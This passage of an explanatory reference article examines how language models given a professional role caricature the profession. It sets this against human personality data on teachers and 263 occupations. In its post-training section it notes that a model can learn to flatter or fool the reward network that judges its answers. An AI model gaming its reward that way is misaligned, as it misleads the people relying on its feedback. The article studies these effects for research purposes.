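# Why language models given a professional role caricature the profession

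## What does it mean for a model to caricature a profession?

Users can instruct a large language model, a program that produces text, to answer as a teacher, a judge, a nurse or a member of any other profession. This instruction is called a role prompt. The resulting character is often recognisable as a member of the profession, but it shows the profession's typical traits more purely and uniformly than real practitioners do. Researchers detect this gap by giving the same questions or work tasks to the model and to practitioners, whose scores or choices serve as the human baseline.

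Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) profiled 12 language models in the role of educator, opening their test prompts with "Please play the role of a teacher". The personality test showed the model one description at a time and asked it to rate how closely the description matched its own personality, from 0 (not at all similar) to 6 (completely similar). One description is of a person who would steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. A low rating on this item earns a high score for honesty, and 100 real teachers on average scored lower for honesty on it than the models did.

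That result could mean that the models exaggerated something true of teachers, who may be more honest than most people. It could also mean that the models gave the answer that looks best on any questionnaire, and would have given the same answer if assigned the role of a plumber.

### Role prompts and the training behind the answers

Developers usually put a role prompt in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, from general products such as ChatGPT to single-purpose chatbots. Over 90% contained instructions about role or identity, and many of these, though not all, name an occupation.

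How a model interprets the prompt depends on two stages of training. In the first, the developer trains a network to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting base model continues text and does not follow instructions. Given an exam question, it may well write another one. Because its training text describes many teachers and judges, it may have learned an archetype of each profession, which is the typical or ideal figure in those texts.

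Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly starts with examples of instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Often a second, smaller network that has learned to predict human preferences judges the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, warns that a model can learn to flatter or fool this network.

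Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a base model can simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A role prompt therefore adds a second character to a model that already has a strong default one, and the two can mix. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Qwen 3 32B was prompted to be a nutritionist and introduced itself as "your AI Nutritionist".

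### How a questionnaire turns answers into traits

Much of the evidence on role prompts comes from personality questionnaires, because people and models can answer the same items. The two dominant systems of traits are the Big Five and HEXACO. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. HEXACO adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, and has emotionality in place of neuroticism. Lee and Ashton, who developed the HEXACO scales, write in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* that people with very high honesty-humility avoid manipulating others for gain and feel little temptation to break rules.

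Emotionality is only a rough counterpart of neuroticism. *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009), which introduced the short questionnaire Jiang and colleagues used, reports a correlation of 0.53 between the two among college students, compared with 0.75 between the two versions of conscientiousness. Emotionality includes empathy and sentimental attachment as well as fear and worry, so a low score can depict a calm professional or a cold one, and whether people admire high or low scores is less obvious than it is for honesty.

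The HEXACO-60 has ten items per trait, and a trait score is the average over its items. Ashton and Lee's respondents rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 60 items, 29 are reverse-worded, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score. The teacher test uses a 0-to-6 scale, and scoring subtracts the rating of a reverse-worded item from 6. A 0 on the item about stealing a million dollars therefore becomes a 6 for honesty. Mixing the wordings guards against response styles, which are habits of answering that don't depend on an item's content. Someone who agrees with every item scores near the middle of a balanced scale.

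Real people seldom reach the ends of these scales. Ashton and Lee found that 0.7% of 734 adults in Oregon had the highest possible honesty-humility score, and no other trait in either of their samples had a larger share at either extreme. Researchers often compare results across scales by converting them to T-scores, which set the population mean at 50 and the standard deviation at 10.

### The three parts of a caricature

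A caricature of a profession is a recognisable but distorted portrait of it. It can combine up to three distortions, in any mixture. Idealisation shifts answers toward what is socially admired, whatever the profession. Exaggeration makes differences between professions larger than they are among real people, though in the same direction. Loss of variety makes the simulated members of a profession differ less from one another than real members do.

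Idealisation and exaggeration both move averages, and a simple equation separates them. For a single trait, let h_j be the mean of real practitioners in profession j, and let m_j be the mean of the model's answers in that role. Both are distances from the general population's mean, on the same items and the same scale. Then

m_j = a + b·h_j + e_j

The constant a is the shift that all professions share. It is idealisation when it goes in the admired direction, which is upward for honesty and downward for neuroticism. The slope b compares the model's differences between professions with the real ones. A slope of 1 means the differences are the right size, a slope above 1 means the model exaggerates them, and a slope of 0 means it plays the same character under every job title. The remainder e_j is specific to one profession and represents a mistaken stereotype, such as a belief that accountants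 are timid when they are not. The equation was devised for this reference and is not a published measure.

This example uses invented T-scores for conscientiousness in three professions. Real glassblowers average 3 points below the population, ferry pilots match it, and archivists average 3 points above it. The table shows the model's means under different distortions, assuming it has no mistaken stereotypes.

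| Profession | Practitioners (h) | Idealisation only (a = 3, b = 1) | Exaggeration only (a = 0, b = 2) | Both (a = 3, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassblowers | −3 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Ferry pilots | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Archivists | +3 | +6 | +6 | +9 |

Suppose a research team tests only archivists and finds the model at +6. Idealisation alone could produce that number, as could exaggeration alone, or a stereotype that is wrong by 3 points, with a at 0 and b at 1. The team has one equation and three unknowns, and testing the same profession again will not add another equation. Testing only glassblowers would mislead the team even more. If the model both idealises and exaggerates, the shift and the stretch cancel for glassblowers, so the model matches real glassblowers exactly while overshooting archivists by 6 points. The same problem arises with the teacher who would never steal a million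 dollars, because a gap between the model's teachers and real teachers is evidence of distortion but doesn't show which kind.

Even three professions are too few. If the model's ferry pilots in the last column came out at 0 instead of +3, because texts portray them as careless, the best-fitting line would have a = 2 and b = 2, with remainders of +1, −2 and +1. One mistaken stereotype would have lowered the estimate of idealisation and produced remainders for the other two professions as well. A convincing estimate needs many professions and good human data for each, since random error in the practitioners' means pulls b toward zero and hides exaggeration.

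Loss of variety has to be measured separately, by dividing the standard deviation among simulated members of a profession by the standard deviation among real ones. A ratio below 1 is a loss. *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* (Judd, Park and colleagues, 1995) makes a similar distinction in people's stereotypes. It separates perceived stereotypicality, the degree to which people think a group has its stereotypic attributes and lacks the contrary ones, from perceived dispersion, how widely they think its members vary around the group's mean. The study measured stereotypicality by asking students what percentage of a group had each attribute, and dispersion by asking where its highest and lowest members stood. The two can be quite unrelated. Likewise, a model could represent the average nurse correctly and still make its simulated nurses too similar to one another.

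Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, applied the ratio to members of the American public. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, had it answer new questions as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. The model's answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Since so much personal detail did not restore the variety, a job title alone seems unlikely to. However, the ratio depends on how a study creates its simulated individuals. Jiang and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent answer, which is a sensible way to get a stable score but discards the variation between a model's answers.

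The parts can also interact because rating scales have limits. If idealisation pushes every simulated teacher close to 6 out of 6 for honesty, teachers have little room to differ from one another or from judges, so the spread shrinks and b falls for a purely arithmetical reason.

### An earlier definition: CoMPosT

The best-known earlier attempt to measure caricature in language models, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), studied social groups rather than occupations. It adopted an older account of drawn and literary caricature, in which a caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. A simulation counted as a caricature if it met two criteria. Individuation meant that it differed recognisably from the model's default answer. Exaggeration meant that it emphasised the traits of the persona (the kind of person the model was imitating) at the expense of a real response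 to the topic.

The study tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with 15 personas. One was simply "person", and the others were defined by race or ethnicity, gender, political ideology or age. In one setting, the model wrote online forum comments on pairs of general and specific topics. In the other, it answered interview questions from opinion surveys. The model wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

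For individuation, Cheng and colleagues converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and trained a classifier to tell a persona's texts from those of the default "person". Its accuracy on texts it had not seen was the score, with 0.5 as chance. For exaggeration, they had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic, and on the topic with no persona. The words that statistically distinguished the two sets defined an axis with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. If x is the average similarity of the simulation to that axis, x_p that of the persona-only texts and x_t that of the topic-only texts, then

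exaggeration = (x − x_t) / (x_p − x_t)

A score of 0 means the simulation reads like an ordinary comment on the topic. A score of 1 means it reads as if the model had no topic and could write only about its assigned role.

The classifier beat chance for every persona, and in the interviews its mean accuracy exceeded 0.95 for all of them, so the personas differed mainly in their exaggeration scores. In the forum setting, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. The highest-scoring personas in the interviews were similar, with an 80-year-old in place of the Black persona. Men and women scored low. Broad and uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships or finance produced the most caricature, and the score fell as topics became more specific.

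Both comparison points in this method come from the model itself. No nonbinary or conservative person answered the questions, so a high score doesn't show that the simulation is more extreme than real members of the group. The method measures each persona against the model's default "person", so it would mostly miss an idealising shift common to that default and every persona. Cheng and colleagues also noted that a low score doesn't mean a simulation is free of stereotypes. GPT-4's "woman" scored low even though she wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner. For professions, existing surveys of practitioners can provide much of the missing human comparison.

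### Resembling a practitioner and doing the job well

A model can do a practitioner's work well without closely resembling a practitioner. Many experiments with role prompts measure only how well the model does the work. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025), for example, assigned models occupations such as scientist and tested them on multiple-choice questions. If a "scientist" prompt raises the number of correct answers, the prompt is useful, but the result doesn't show whether the model answers as scientists do, including making the same mistakes.

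The two aims can conflict. When Peng and colleagues asked questions with objectively correct answers, the model tended to display perfect knowledge, which the people it was imitating did not have. An examiner would count that as success, but it would be useless to a researcher who wanted to know how many people misunderstand a hidden fee.

A recognisable portrayal can still be a caricature. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had a language model grade answers from 0 to 3 for how strongly and naturally they expressed an assigned occupation, and asked a judge that did not know the occupation to pick it from six options. These are reasonable checks on whether the model has adopted the role, but a caricature could pass them easily because it exaggerates the features that make a lawyer easy to recognise. Detecting that exaggeration requires a comparison with real lawyers.

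## How different are real practitioners from everyone else?

To judge whether a model exaggerates a profession, we need to know how much real members of that profession differ from other people. *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024) reports the most extensive published measurements, based on questionnaires from 68,540 adults in the Estonian Biobank, whose roughly 200,000 members have donated genetic samples for research. Each participant rated 198 short self-descriptions on a six-point scale and typed in the title of their main job. The Big Five scores came from 60 of these items. For 19,989 participants, someone who knew them, usually a partner or spouse, answered the same items about them.

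The researchers grouped the job titles using an international classification of occupations. They dropped occupations with fewer than 25 people and drew 1,000 people at random from each of the 12 largest, which left 59,027 people in 263 occupations. They also removed the average effects of age and gender from the scores. Otherwise an occupation full of young men would look distinctive partly because young men differ from other people.

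### How much a job title reveals

The main result is the share of variance that occupation explains, written η² (eta squared):

η² = variance between occupations / total variance among people

Differences between occupations made up 2% of the variance in agreeableness and in conscientiousness, 3% in neuroticism, 4% in extraversion and 7% in openness. This share would be 100% if everyone in each occupation had the same score, and 0% if all occupations had the same mean.

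Occupation accounts for little of the variation in personality, even in openness, where its share is largest. T-scores have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. For openness, 7 of that 100 lies between occupations and 93 among people who do the same job. The square roots give standard deviations of about 2.6 points for the occupational means and about 9.6 for people within an occupation. Someone who guessed a stranger's openness without knowing their job would typically miss by 10 points. Knowing the job would reduce that error to 9.6 points, and for agreeableness only to 9.9.

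Even these shares are slightly too high. If jobs had nothing to do with personality, chance differences between the means of 263 groups, with 59,027 people in total, would still produce a share of about 0.4%.

Results from Germany are similar. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, compared pairs of people from a representative national survey by adding up the differences between their answers to 15 personality items, for a total between 0 and 90. In 2005 the average total was 23.43 for all pairs and 22.83 for pairs in the same occupation, a difference of less than 3%. The study also followed workers over 12 years and found three very small effects that make people in the same occupation alike: similar people join similar occupations, people who differ from others in their occupation leave more often, and those who stay grow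 more similar.

Particular jobs can differ widely even when the average effect is small. The ten occupations with the highest mean openness scored 11.1 points above the ten with the lowest. The gap was narrowest for agreeableness, at 6.3 points. But Anni and colleagues report that in 57% of the occupations, every Big Five mean was within 3 points of the population's.

Narrower traits distinguish jobs better than broad ones. Occupation explained 12% of the variance in answers to "Want to be in charge" and 9% for "Need a creative outlet". Visual artists averaged 63.44 on the creative outlet item, with a standard deviation of only 5.85. So a model that gives every simulated painter a strong creative urge is closer to the truth than one that makes every painter anxious.

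### How far professions overlap with the public

Means and standard deviations make it possible to work out how often a member of a profession outscores a member of the public. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the difference between two randomly chosen people does too, and the probability is

P = Φ( (M − 50) / √(SD² + 10²) )

Here M and SD are the profession's mean and standard deviation, 50 and 10 are the population's, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Actors had the highest mean neuroticism of all 263 occupations, at 57.94 (SD 10.97). That is 7.94 points above the population mean. Dividing 7.94 by 14.84 gives 0.535, which corresponds to a probability of 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

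| Occupation | Trait | Mean | SD | People | Chance of outscoring a random adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artists | Openness | 58.52 | 9.53 | 208 | 73% |
| Actors | Neuroticism | 57.94 | 10.97 | 63 | 70% |
| Electronics engineers | Agreeableness | 55.71 | 9.81 | 50 | 66% |
| Finance managers | Conscientiousness | 53.42 | 8.99 | 393 | 60% |
| Psychologists | Conscientiousness | 46.46 | 10.49 | 245 | 40% |
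| Software developers | Extraversion | 44.90 | 10.60 | 876 | 36% |

Actors and software developers are among the most distinctive occupations in the data. Even so, on the same assumption, nearly a quarter of actors are calmer than the average adult, and more than a third of software developers are more outgoing than a randomly chosen adult.

These figures can be used to check a model for both exaggeration and loss of variety. No occupation had a mean above 53.90 for conscientiousness, so if a model's simulated finance managers averaged 60 on a comparable scale, they would be more conscientious than any of the 263 real groups. The researchers also list the ten highest and ten lowest occupations for each trait. The smallest standard deviation among those 100 entries is 7.96, for the conscientiousness of ships' deck officers and pilots, which is about 80% of the standard deviation in the population.

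Some narrowing is realistic, though. Occupations with a higher mean for conscientiousness or extraversion tended to vary less in that trait (correlations of −0.42 and −0.32). Anni and colleagues suggest that employers can be more selective about these traits in some jobs. A simulated team of finance managers should vary a little less than the public.

### Where intuition holds and where it fails

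Many of the rankings match what most people would expect. Artists, writers and university teachers scored high in openness. Advertising managers and actors were the most extraverted, while estate agents and sales managers were among the least agreeable. Pilots scored low in neuroticism because the Estonian Flight Academy screens applicants for stress tolerance.

Other results contradict familiar images of the professions. Electronics engineers had the highest mean agreeableness of any occupation and the second-lowest conscientiousness. Psychologists were high in agreeableness and openness but had the eighth-lowest conscientiousness. Chefs were among the ten most conscientious groups. Judges, whom fiction often portrays as stern, were among the three groups least inclined to agree that "we should be tough on crime".

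Some of these surprises are better supported than others. There were only 50 electronics engineers, so random error alone could easily move their mean by 1.4 points, and chance probably helps raise whichever of the 263 groups comes top. Anni and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the mean of each small group toward that of a broader category of similar jobs, by 50% for a group of 25 people, 20% for a group of 50 and 6% for a group of 100. Some doubt remains, and a British study by Wolfram (2023) found electrical engineers among the least agreeable workers. Software developers are better evidence of high agreeableness in technical jobs, because they also made the top ten and their mean of 52.96 comes from 876 people. The result for psychologists is also firm, at least for this sample, because their mean is 3.5 points below the population's and its random error is about 0.7.

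### What a job demands and who does it

Good human data exist for few professions, so a researcher might use job descriptions instead. The best-known source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. Its "work styles" are personal characteristics that matter at work, such as cooperation or attention to detail. When Anni and colleagues made their comparison, a few dozen workers or experts per occupation had rated how important each of 16 styles was for the job. The researchers correlated these ratings with the mean traits of Estonians in 213 matching occupations.

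Agreeableness had no significant correlation with any work style. People in jobs that called for more concern for others or more cooperation were hardly more agreeable (correlations of 0.08 and 0.10). Conscientiousness correlated only weakly with attention to detail (0.08) and dependability (0.18). Openness and extraversion followed the work-style ratings more closely, with correlations as high as 0.59 between openness and persistence and 0.48 between extraversion and social orientation.

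One likely reason is that nearly every employer wants careful and dependable staff, so the share of conscientious people differs little from job to job, even where the work makes carefulness especially important. The correlations may also be low partly because the ratings came from few people and a short questionnaire. Either way, the demands of nursing or teaching are an unreliable guide to how nurses and teachers differ from other people. A model that infers a nurse's personality from the demands of nursing could be wrong even if its information about the job were perfect.

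The current O*NET ratings are even less suitable as a human baseline, because testing a role-prompted model against them would partly mean comparing one language model with another. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how O*NET replaced its old work styles with a new set of 21. A language model rated the styles from O*NET's own job information, with experts' ratings as the standard for checking it, and this method supplied ratings for 891 occupations. O*NET's *Work Styles* data file gives the source of the ratings as "AI/Expert". Its scale runs from −3, for a style that is very detrimental to performance, to +3, for one that is very beneficial.

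### How far to trust the human baseline

The Estonian rankings are similar when other people do the rating. Across 176 occupations, the correlation between average self-ratings and average informant ratings ranged from 0.63 for agreeableness to 0.90 for openness, and occupation explained similar shares of variance in both. Some of that agreement arises because both sets of ratings describe some of the same people. When the researchers compared informants' ratings with the self-reports of different people, the correlations fell to 0.47 for agreeableness and 0.86 for openness. Informants also know what the person does for a living, so a shared stereotype could influence their answers too.

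The spread within an occupation is harder to measure reliably than the average. Occupations' standard deviations correlated at only 0.23 to 0.32 between self-reports and informant ratings. The data support the claim that practitioners vary about as much as other people, but they are weak evidence about which professions vary most.

Wolfram's British data provide a check on the Estonian results. Across the 217 occupations that both studies covered, the correlations between their occupational means ranged from 0.48 to 0.71 before any adjustment for age and gender. With adjusted Estonian scores, they ranged from 0.25 for agreeableness to 0.63 for openness. Wolfram found larger differences, with occupation explaining 7% to 10% of the variance, but used only three questions per trait. Wolfram also refined the occupational means with job characteristics from O*NET, which may account for some of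 the larger differences. The studies agree well enough to trust the broad pattern for openness and extraversion, but claims about how agreeable a particular profession is need more caution.

Adjusting for age and gender matters when comparing real practitioners with models. Without the adjustment, the share of variance explained by occupation in the Estonian data rises from 3% to 7% for neuroticism and from 2% to 4% for agreeableness. An instruction to answer as a nurse doesn't specify age or gender, so a model may answer as someone of a typical nurse's age and gender. In that case, unadjusted scores would be the fairer baseline.

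The sample has limits as well. Participants volunteered after the Biobank emailed 182,405 members and offered feedback on their personality as an incentive. About 70% were women. Managers and professionals were over-represented, while craft workers, machine operators and people in elementary occupations such as cleaning were under-represented. Because professionals tend to be high in openness, the sample's average openness is probably above the country's, which would make artists look slightly less unusual than they are and plumbers slightly more unusual. The results also come from one small country.

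Finally, the human participants may have flattered themselves, though people taking a research survey have less reason to than people who want a job. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, found that applicants distorted their answers significantly more than people already in the job. Scores collected during hiring would therefore be a poor baseline, because they already contain some idealisation and a model that idealises could match them. Estonian participants whose work depends on making a good impression may still have flattered themselves more than others did, but the similar results from informants suggest that this did not create the differences between occupations.

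### How accurate are people's own images of professions?

Models learn from text that people wrote, so it matters whether people's beliefs about professions are accurate. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* defines a stereotype's accuracy as the match between people's beliefs about a group and the group's measured characteristics. Many stereotypes are fairly accurate by that standard, although those about national character and political groups often are not. Anni and colleagues judged their occupational rankings to be generally intuitive, but they did not test this by asking a separate group of people to predict the scores.

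Research on gender provides a rough analogy. According to PsyPost's *gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, people correctly identified whether men or women scored higher on a characteristic 85% of the time, but they overestimated the size of personality differences. If beliefs about jobs follow the same pattern, they would exaggerate small real differences between professions.

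A more direct test is to ask people to answer a questionnaire as if they belonged to a profession, which is similar to giving a model a role prompt. Mahar, Cologon and Duck (1995) did this in *Response strategies when faking personality questionnaires in a vocational selection setting*, using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into personality types. Participants answered it normally, to make the best general impression, as they thought a typical psychiatric nurse would, and as if applying for a job as one. Their answers as job applicants were closest to the ones they gave for a typical nurse, and both sets produced the same personality type. Neither set matched the profiles of actual psychiatric nurses.

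Mahar, Coburn and colleagues (2006), in *Stereotyping as a response strategy when faking personality questionnaires*, found that people faking their answers to get a job relied mainly on the stereotype of its members but left out the negative parts. This held for two occupations, whether or not the participants were training for the one in question. Human role-players therefore also combine a stereotype with idealisation, though these participants had a motive to impress, which a role prompt may not include.

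More information about a job did not help people fake the ideal personality profile for it. In *Faking personality questionnaires in personnel selection* (2001), Dalen, Stanton and Roberts gave some participants only a job title, others a job description, and others a specification of the person the employer wanted. All three groups produced similar profiles, apparently based on the same stereotype, and none matched the ideal.

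## How do role-prompted models score on personality and value questionnaires?

People who answer a questionnaire as if they belonged to a profession tend to combine the profession's stereotype with flattering answers. The most direct evidence on whether language models do something similar comes from the educator-role study, in which Jiang and colleagues compared models in the role of a teacher with 100 working teachers. The revised version has 14 model entries, up from 12, and two of them are Qwen3-235B with its reasoning mode on and off. The others include Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

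### More honest and less emotional than real teachers

Each model rated the 60 items of the HEXACO-60 and 78 statements about traits relevant to teaching. It received one item at a time, in English and in random order. The table shows some of the HEXACO scores, which can range from 0 to 6. The last row averages all 14 entries.

| Model as teacher | Honesty-humility | Emotionality | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness |
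|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 5.90 | 1.95 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 5.40 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.75 | 1.40 | 4.75 | 5.20 | 5.25 | 4.40 |
| Claude 3.7 | 5.60 | 3.10 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 5.20 | 5.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.60 | 3.30 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 4.00 | 2.60 | 3.20 | 3.65 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.35 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Average of 14 | 5.09 | 2.71 | 4.21 | 4.20 | 4.47 | 4.22 |

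The models scored higher than the teachers on honesty-humility and lower on emotionality. Jiang and colleagues plot the teachers' averages on charts without giving the numbers, so the direction of these gaps is clearer than their size. The models also differ a good deal from one another. In the teacher role, QwQ-32B scores close to the maximum on honesty-humility, while Qwen2.5-32B scores close to the middle of the scale on every trait.

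Real teachers had the lowest average of the 15 profiles on 18 of the 60 items. If the profiles had differed only by chance, the teachers would have come last on about four. Six of the 18 items measure honesty-humility, and four each measure extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. None measure emotionality or openness. Teachers were more willing than the models to admit to holding grudges, being disorganised at work and feeling tempted to use counterfeit money. The models seem to idealise teachers, because a high score on any of the four traits where teachers came last is flattering.

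The real teachers had the highest average on only two items, both measuring emotionality. One is about fear of physical danger and the other about worrying less than most people. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are limited in "emotional sensitivity and crisis management skills", but a simpler interpretation is that the models portrayed a teacher who is less fearful and less worried than real ones.

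The second questionnaire had 39 original statements, three for each of 13 traits, and GPT-4o wrote three more per trait, for a total of 78. The models scored higher than real teachers on composure and confidence and on honesty and candour, and lower on introversion and quietness. Teachers scored lowest on 21 items, including five of the six on honesty and candour. They scored highest on seven, which the study interprets as evidence that the models have weaker empathy, critical reasoning and resilience. But according to the study's scoring key, three of those seven items measure introversion and quietness, and none measures caring and empathy.

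The models portrayed teachers differently. Their scores for leadership and decisiveness ranged from 2.50 for GLM-Z1-9B to 5.00 for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B scored 5.00 on ten of the 13 traits, which may be due more to a general tendency to answer 5 than to how it represents teachers.

### Are the models really more polarised?

Jiang and colleagues also describe the models' profiles as more polarised than the teachers', with some traits very high and others very low. DeepSeek-R1 fits this description, with 4.35 points between its highest and lowest HEXACO traits, but for Qwen2.5-32B the difference is only 0.90.

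The comparison is unfair because it sets each model's profile against an average of 100 teachers. Suppose one teacher scores 5 for honesty-humility and 2 for emotionality, and another scores 3 and 5. Their averages are 4 and 3.5, which look balanced even though neither teacher is. Many of the 100 teachers would probably look polarised next to their own average. A fairer test would compare each model with the spread of individual teachers, but the study reports only group means for the teachers. But averaging can't explain the direction of the gaps, since the mean of the 14 entries is also highest for honesty-humility and lowest for emotionality.

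Some of the individual scores may also be unstable. The researchers repeated the tests at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and concluded that it had little influence. But DeepSeek-R1's emotionality score was 1.40 at three settings, 1.75 at a fourth and 3.05 at the fifth, even though each item score was the most common of ten answers.

The teacher questionnaire also needs caution. The same 100 teachers provided the human baseline and the check on the expanded scale's reliability. The study gives reliability figures for the six HEXACO traits but for only one of the 13 teaching traits. Even good figures would show only that people answer related items consistently. Items written by a language model might still suit other language models better than they suit teachers.

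### How the simulated teachers handled dilemmas

The study also gave the models 88 dilemmas from school and university life, such as whether to keep a student's confidence when school rules require disclosure. The researchers wrote the first cases, GPT-4o expanded the set, and experts reviewed it. The models had to answer with what they would do and why. Nine raters, who had or were pursuing doctorates in fields such as educational psychology, then assigned each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels of moral development. Pre-conventional reasoning concerns punishment and personal gain, conventional reasoning concerns approval and rules, and post-conventional reasoning appeals to fairness or universal principles. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.799, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

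If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the proportions of answers at the three levels, a model's score is

score = 1·P₁ + 2·P₂ + 3·P₃

On the dilemmas in English, nine of the 14 entries scored between 2.53 and 2.81, so they gave mostly post-conventional answers. The other five scored between 1.97 and 2.00, which is what a model would get by reasoning conventionally about nearly every case. In Chinese, the same five rose to between 2.84 and 2.93. A score of 2.93 requires at least 93% of answers to be post-conventional.

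Jiang and colleagues attribute the change to cultural and ethical norms in the training data. That doesn't easily explain why the Qwen2.5 versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) improved by about 0.9 points while the 32-billion version barely changed, scoring 2.74 in English and 2.72 in Chinese. The tables may also contain an error, because Qwen3-235B without reasoning has identical scores in the two languages, to two decimal places, in all five categories of dilemma.

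Two of the study's other conclusions have less support than it suggests. The study reports that reasoning models scored significantly higher than the others (p = 0.018), but the same test on the 14 overall scores in its English table gives p of about 0.3. It also reports that models did worse on emotionally complex dilemmas than on abstract conflicts of values, but in English the averages for the highest- and lowest-scoring categories differ by only about 0.15 points.

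No human teachers answered the dilemmas in this part of the study, so a score of 2.8 could reflect an idealised version of how teachers reason, or it could be ordinary for them. The answers also describe what a teacher would do, which may differ from what teachers actually do.

In a final test, the prompt described a flawed teacher, who might be incompetent, offensive, lazy or willing to go along with inappropriate requests. Each model replied to 100 combinations of a role description and a student's remark. The raters judged 92% of DeepSeek-R1's replies harmful, compared with 86% of GPT-4.1's, 64% of Claude 3.7's and 13% of Baichuan2-7B's. Most of these models could therefore portray a bad teacher when the prompt described one, even though they produced the idealised teacher when it gave only the job title.

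### The missing control

The personality test used one prompt wording and one profession, which is too few to tell idealisation from exaggeration. A more basic problem is that no model took the questionnaires without a teaching role, so the results can't show how much the word "teacher" changed the answers. Models might seem just as honest and calm without the role.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, gave the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator to 12 small and mid-sized open models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral, without assigning a role. At a temperature near zero, the most common result was ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging), which is thought to be one of the rarest types among people. They note that this profile suits a teacher. If a model already resembles a teacher without being given the role, some of what looks like a caricature of teachers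 may be the model's normal behaviour.

The same study found that most of the models kept their own traits even when a prompt described a different personality in detail. Adding a profession that suited the new personality helped them adopt it. These models are very old, and a Myers-Briggs type doesn't show how extreme a trait is. The study is a good reason to include a control without a role, but it doesn't provide the missing result for GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7.

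### Six occupations in surveys, essays and chats

Studies that vary the role come closer to separating its effect from the model's usual character. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen-2.5, Llama 3 and Ministral families. They chose one occupation from each of the six categories in the psychologist John Holland's theory of careers. Other prompts assigned a mood, a personality or a political position. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and took part in short conversations. GPT-4o then labelled the open-ended texts, for example as introverted or extraverted.

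The study measured consistency with normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(x) · log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the proportion of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. The result is 0 if every response has the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, a 90–10 split gives 0.47 and a 98–2 split gives about 0.14.

Llama-3.3 70B averaged 0.16 for personality labels when the prompt named only an occupation and 0.27 when it specified a personality. Qwen-2.5 32B and Ministral-8B showed the same pattern, so these models displayed a more uniform personality when given a job than when told what personality to have. One reason is that the personality prompts included unflattering traits, such as being antagonistic or careless, which the models struggled to express. When given only a job title, they were free to be agreeable and conscientious.

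Reusens and colleagues present their results for Qwen-2.5 32B as representative. In those results, the model came across as extraverted in every occupation except economist. It also tended to sound happy, agreeable, conscientious and open unless a prompt or a stereotype pushed it in another direction. A favourable shift across different roles would be expected if the model idealises its roles, and the introverted economist looks like an additional effect of occupational stereotyping.

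The study cannot show whether either is larger than in real people, because no economists or members of the other occupations took part. Its labels also hide differences of degree, since a simulated salesperson who is slightly more outgoing than average gets the same "extraverted" label as one who is extremely outgoing. Low entropy therefore does not necessarily mean a loss of variety. People who are all more extraverted than average could get identical labels even if their scores differ widely.

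The role also mattered less in conversation. Answers to questions about taste in music, for instance, seldom gave any sign of the model's assigned occupation. In the study's chat tasks, consistency did not differ significantly between characteristics the prompt had assigned and those it had not. Questionnaires may therefore overstate how strongly a job title shapes everyday replies.

### Salespeople, customers and chat partners

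In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a baseline that the educator-role study lacked. The model played a salesperson in an electronics shop, a customer there, or simply a chat partner. The researchers combined these roles with six personality prompts and three styles of expression, and generated 20 ten-turn dialogues for each combination in both English and Japanese. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how strongly the character expressed each Big Five trait.

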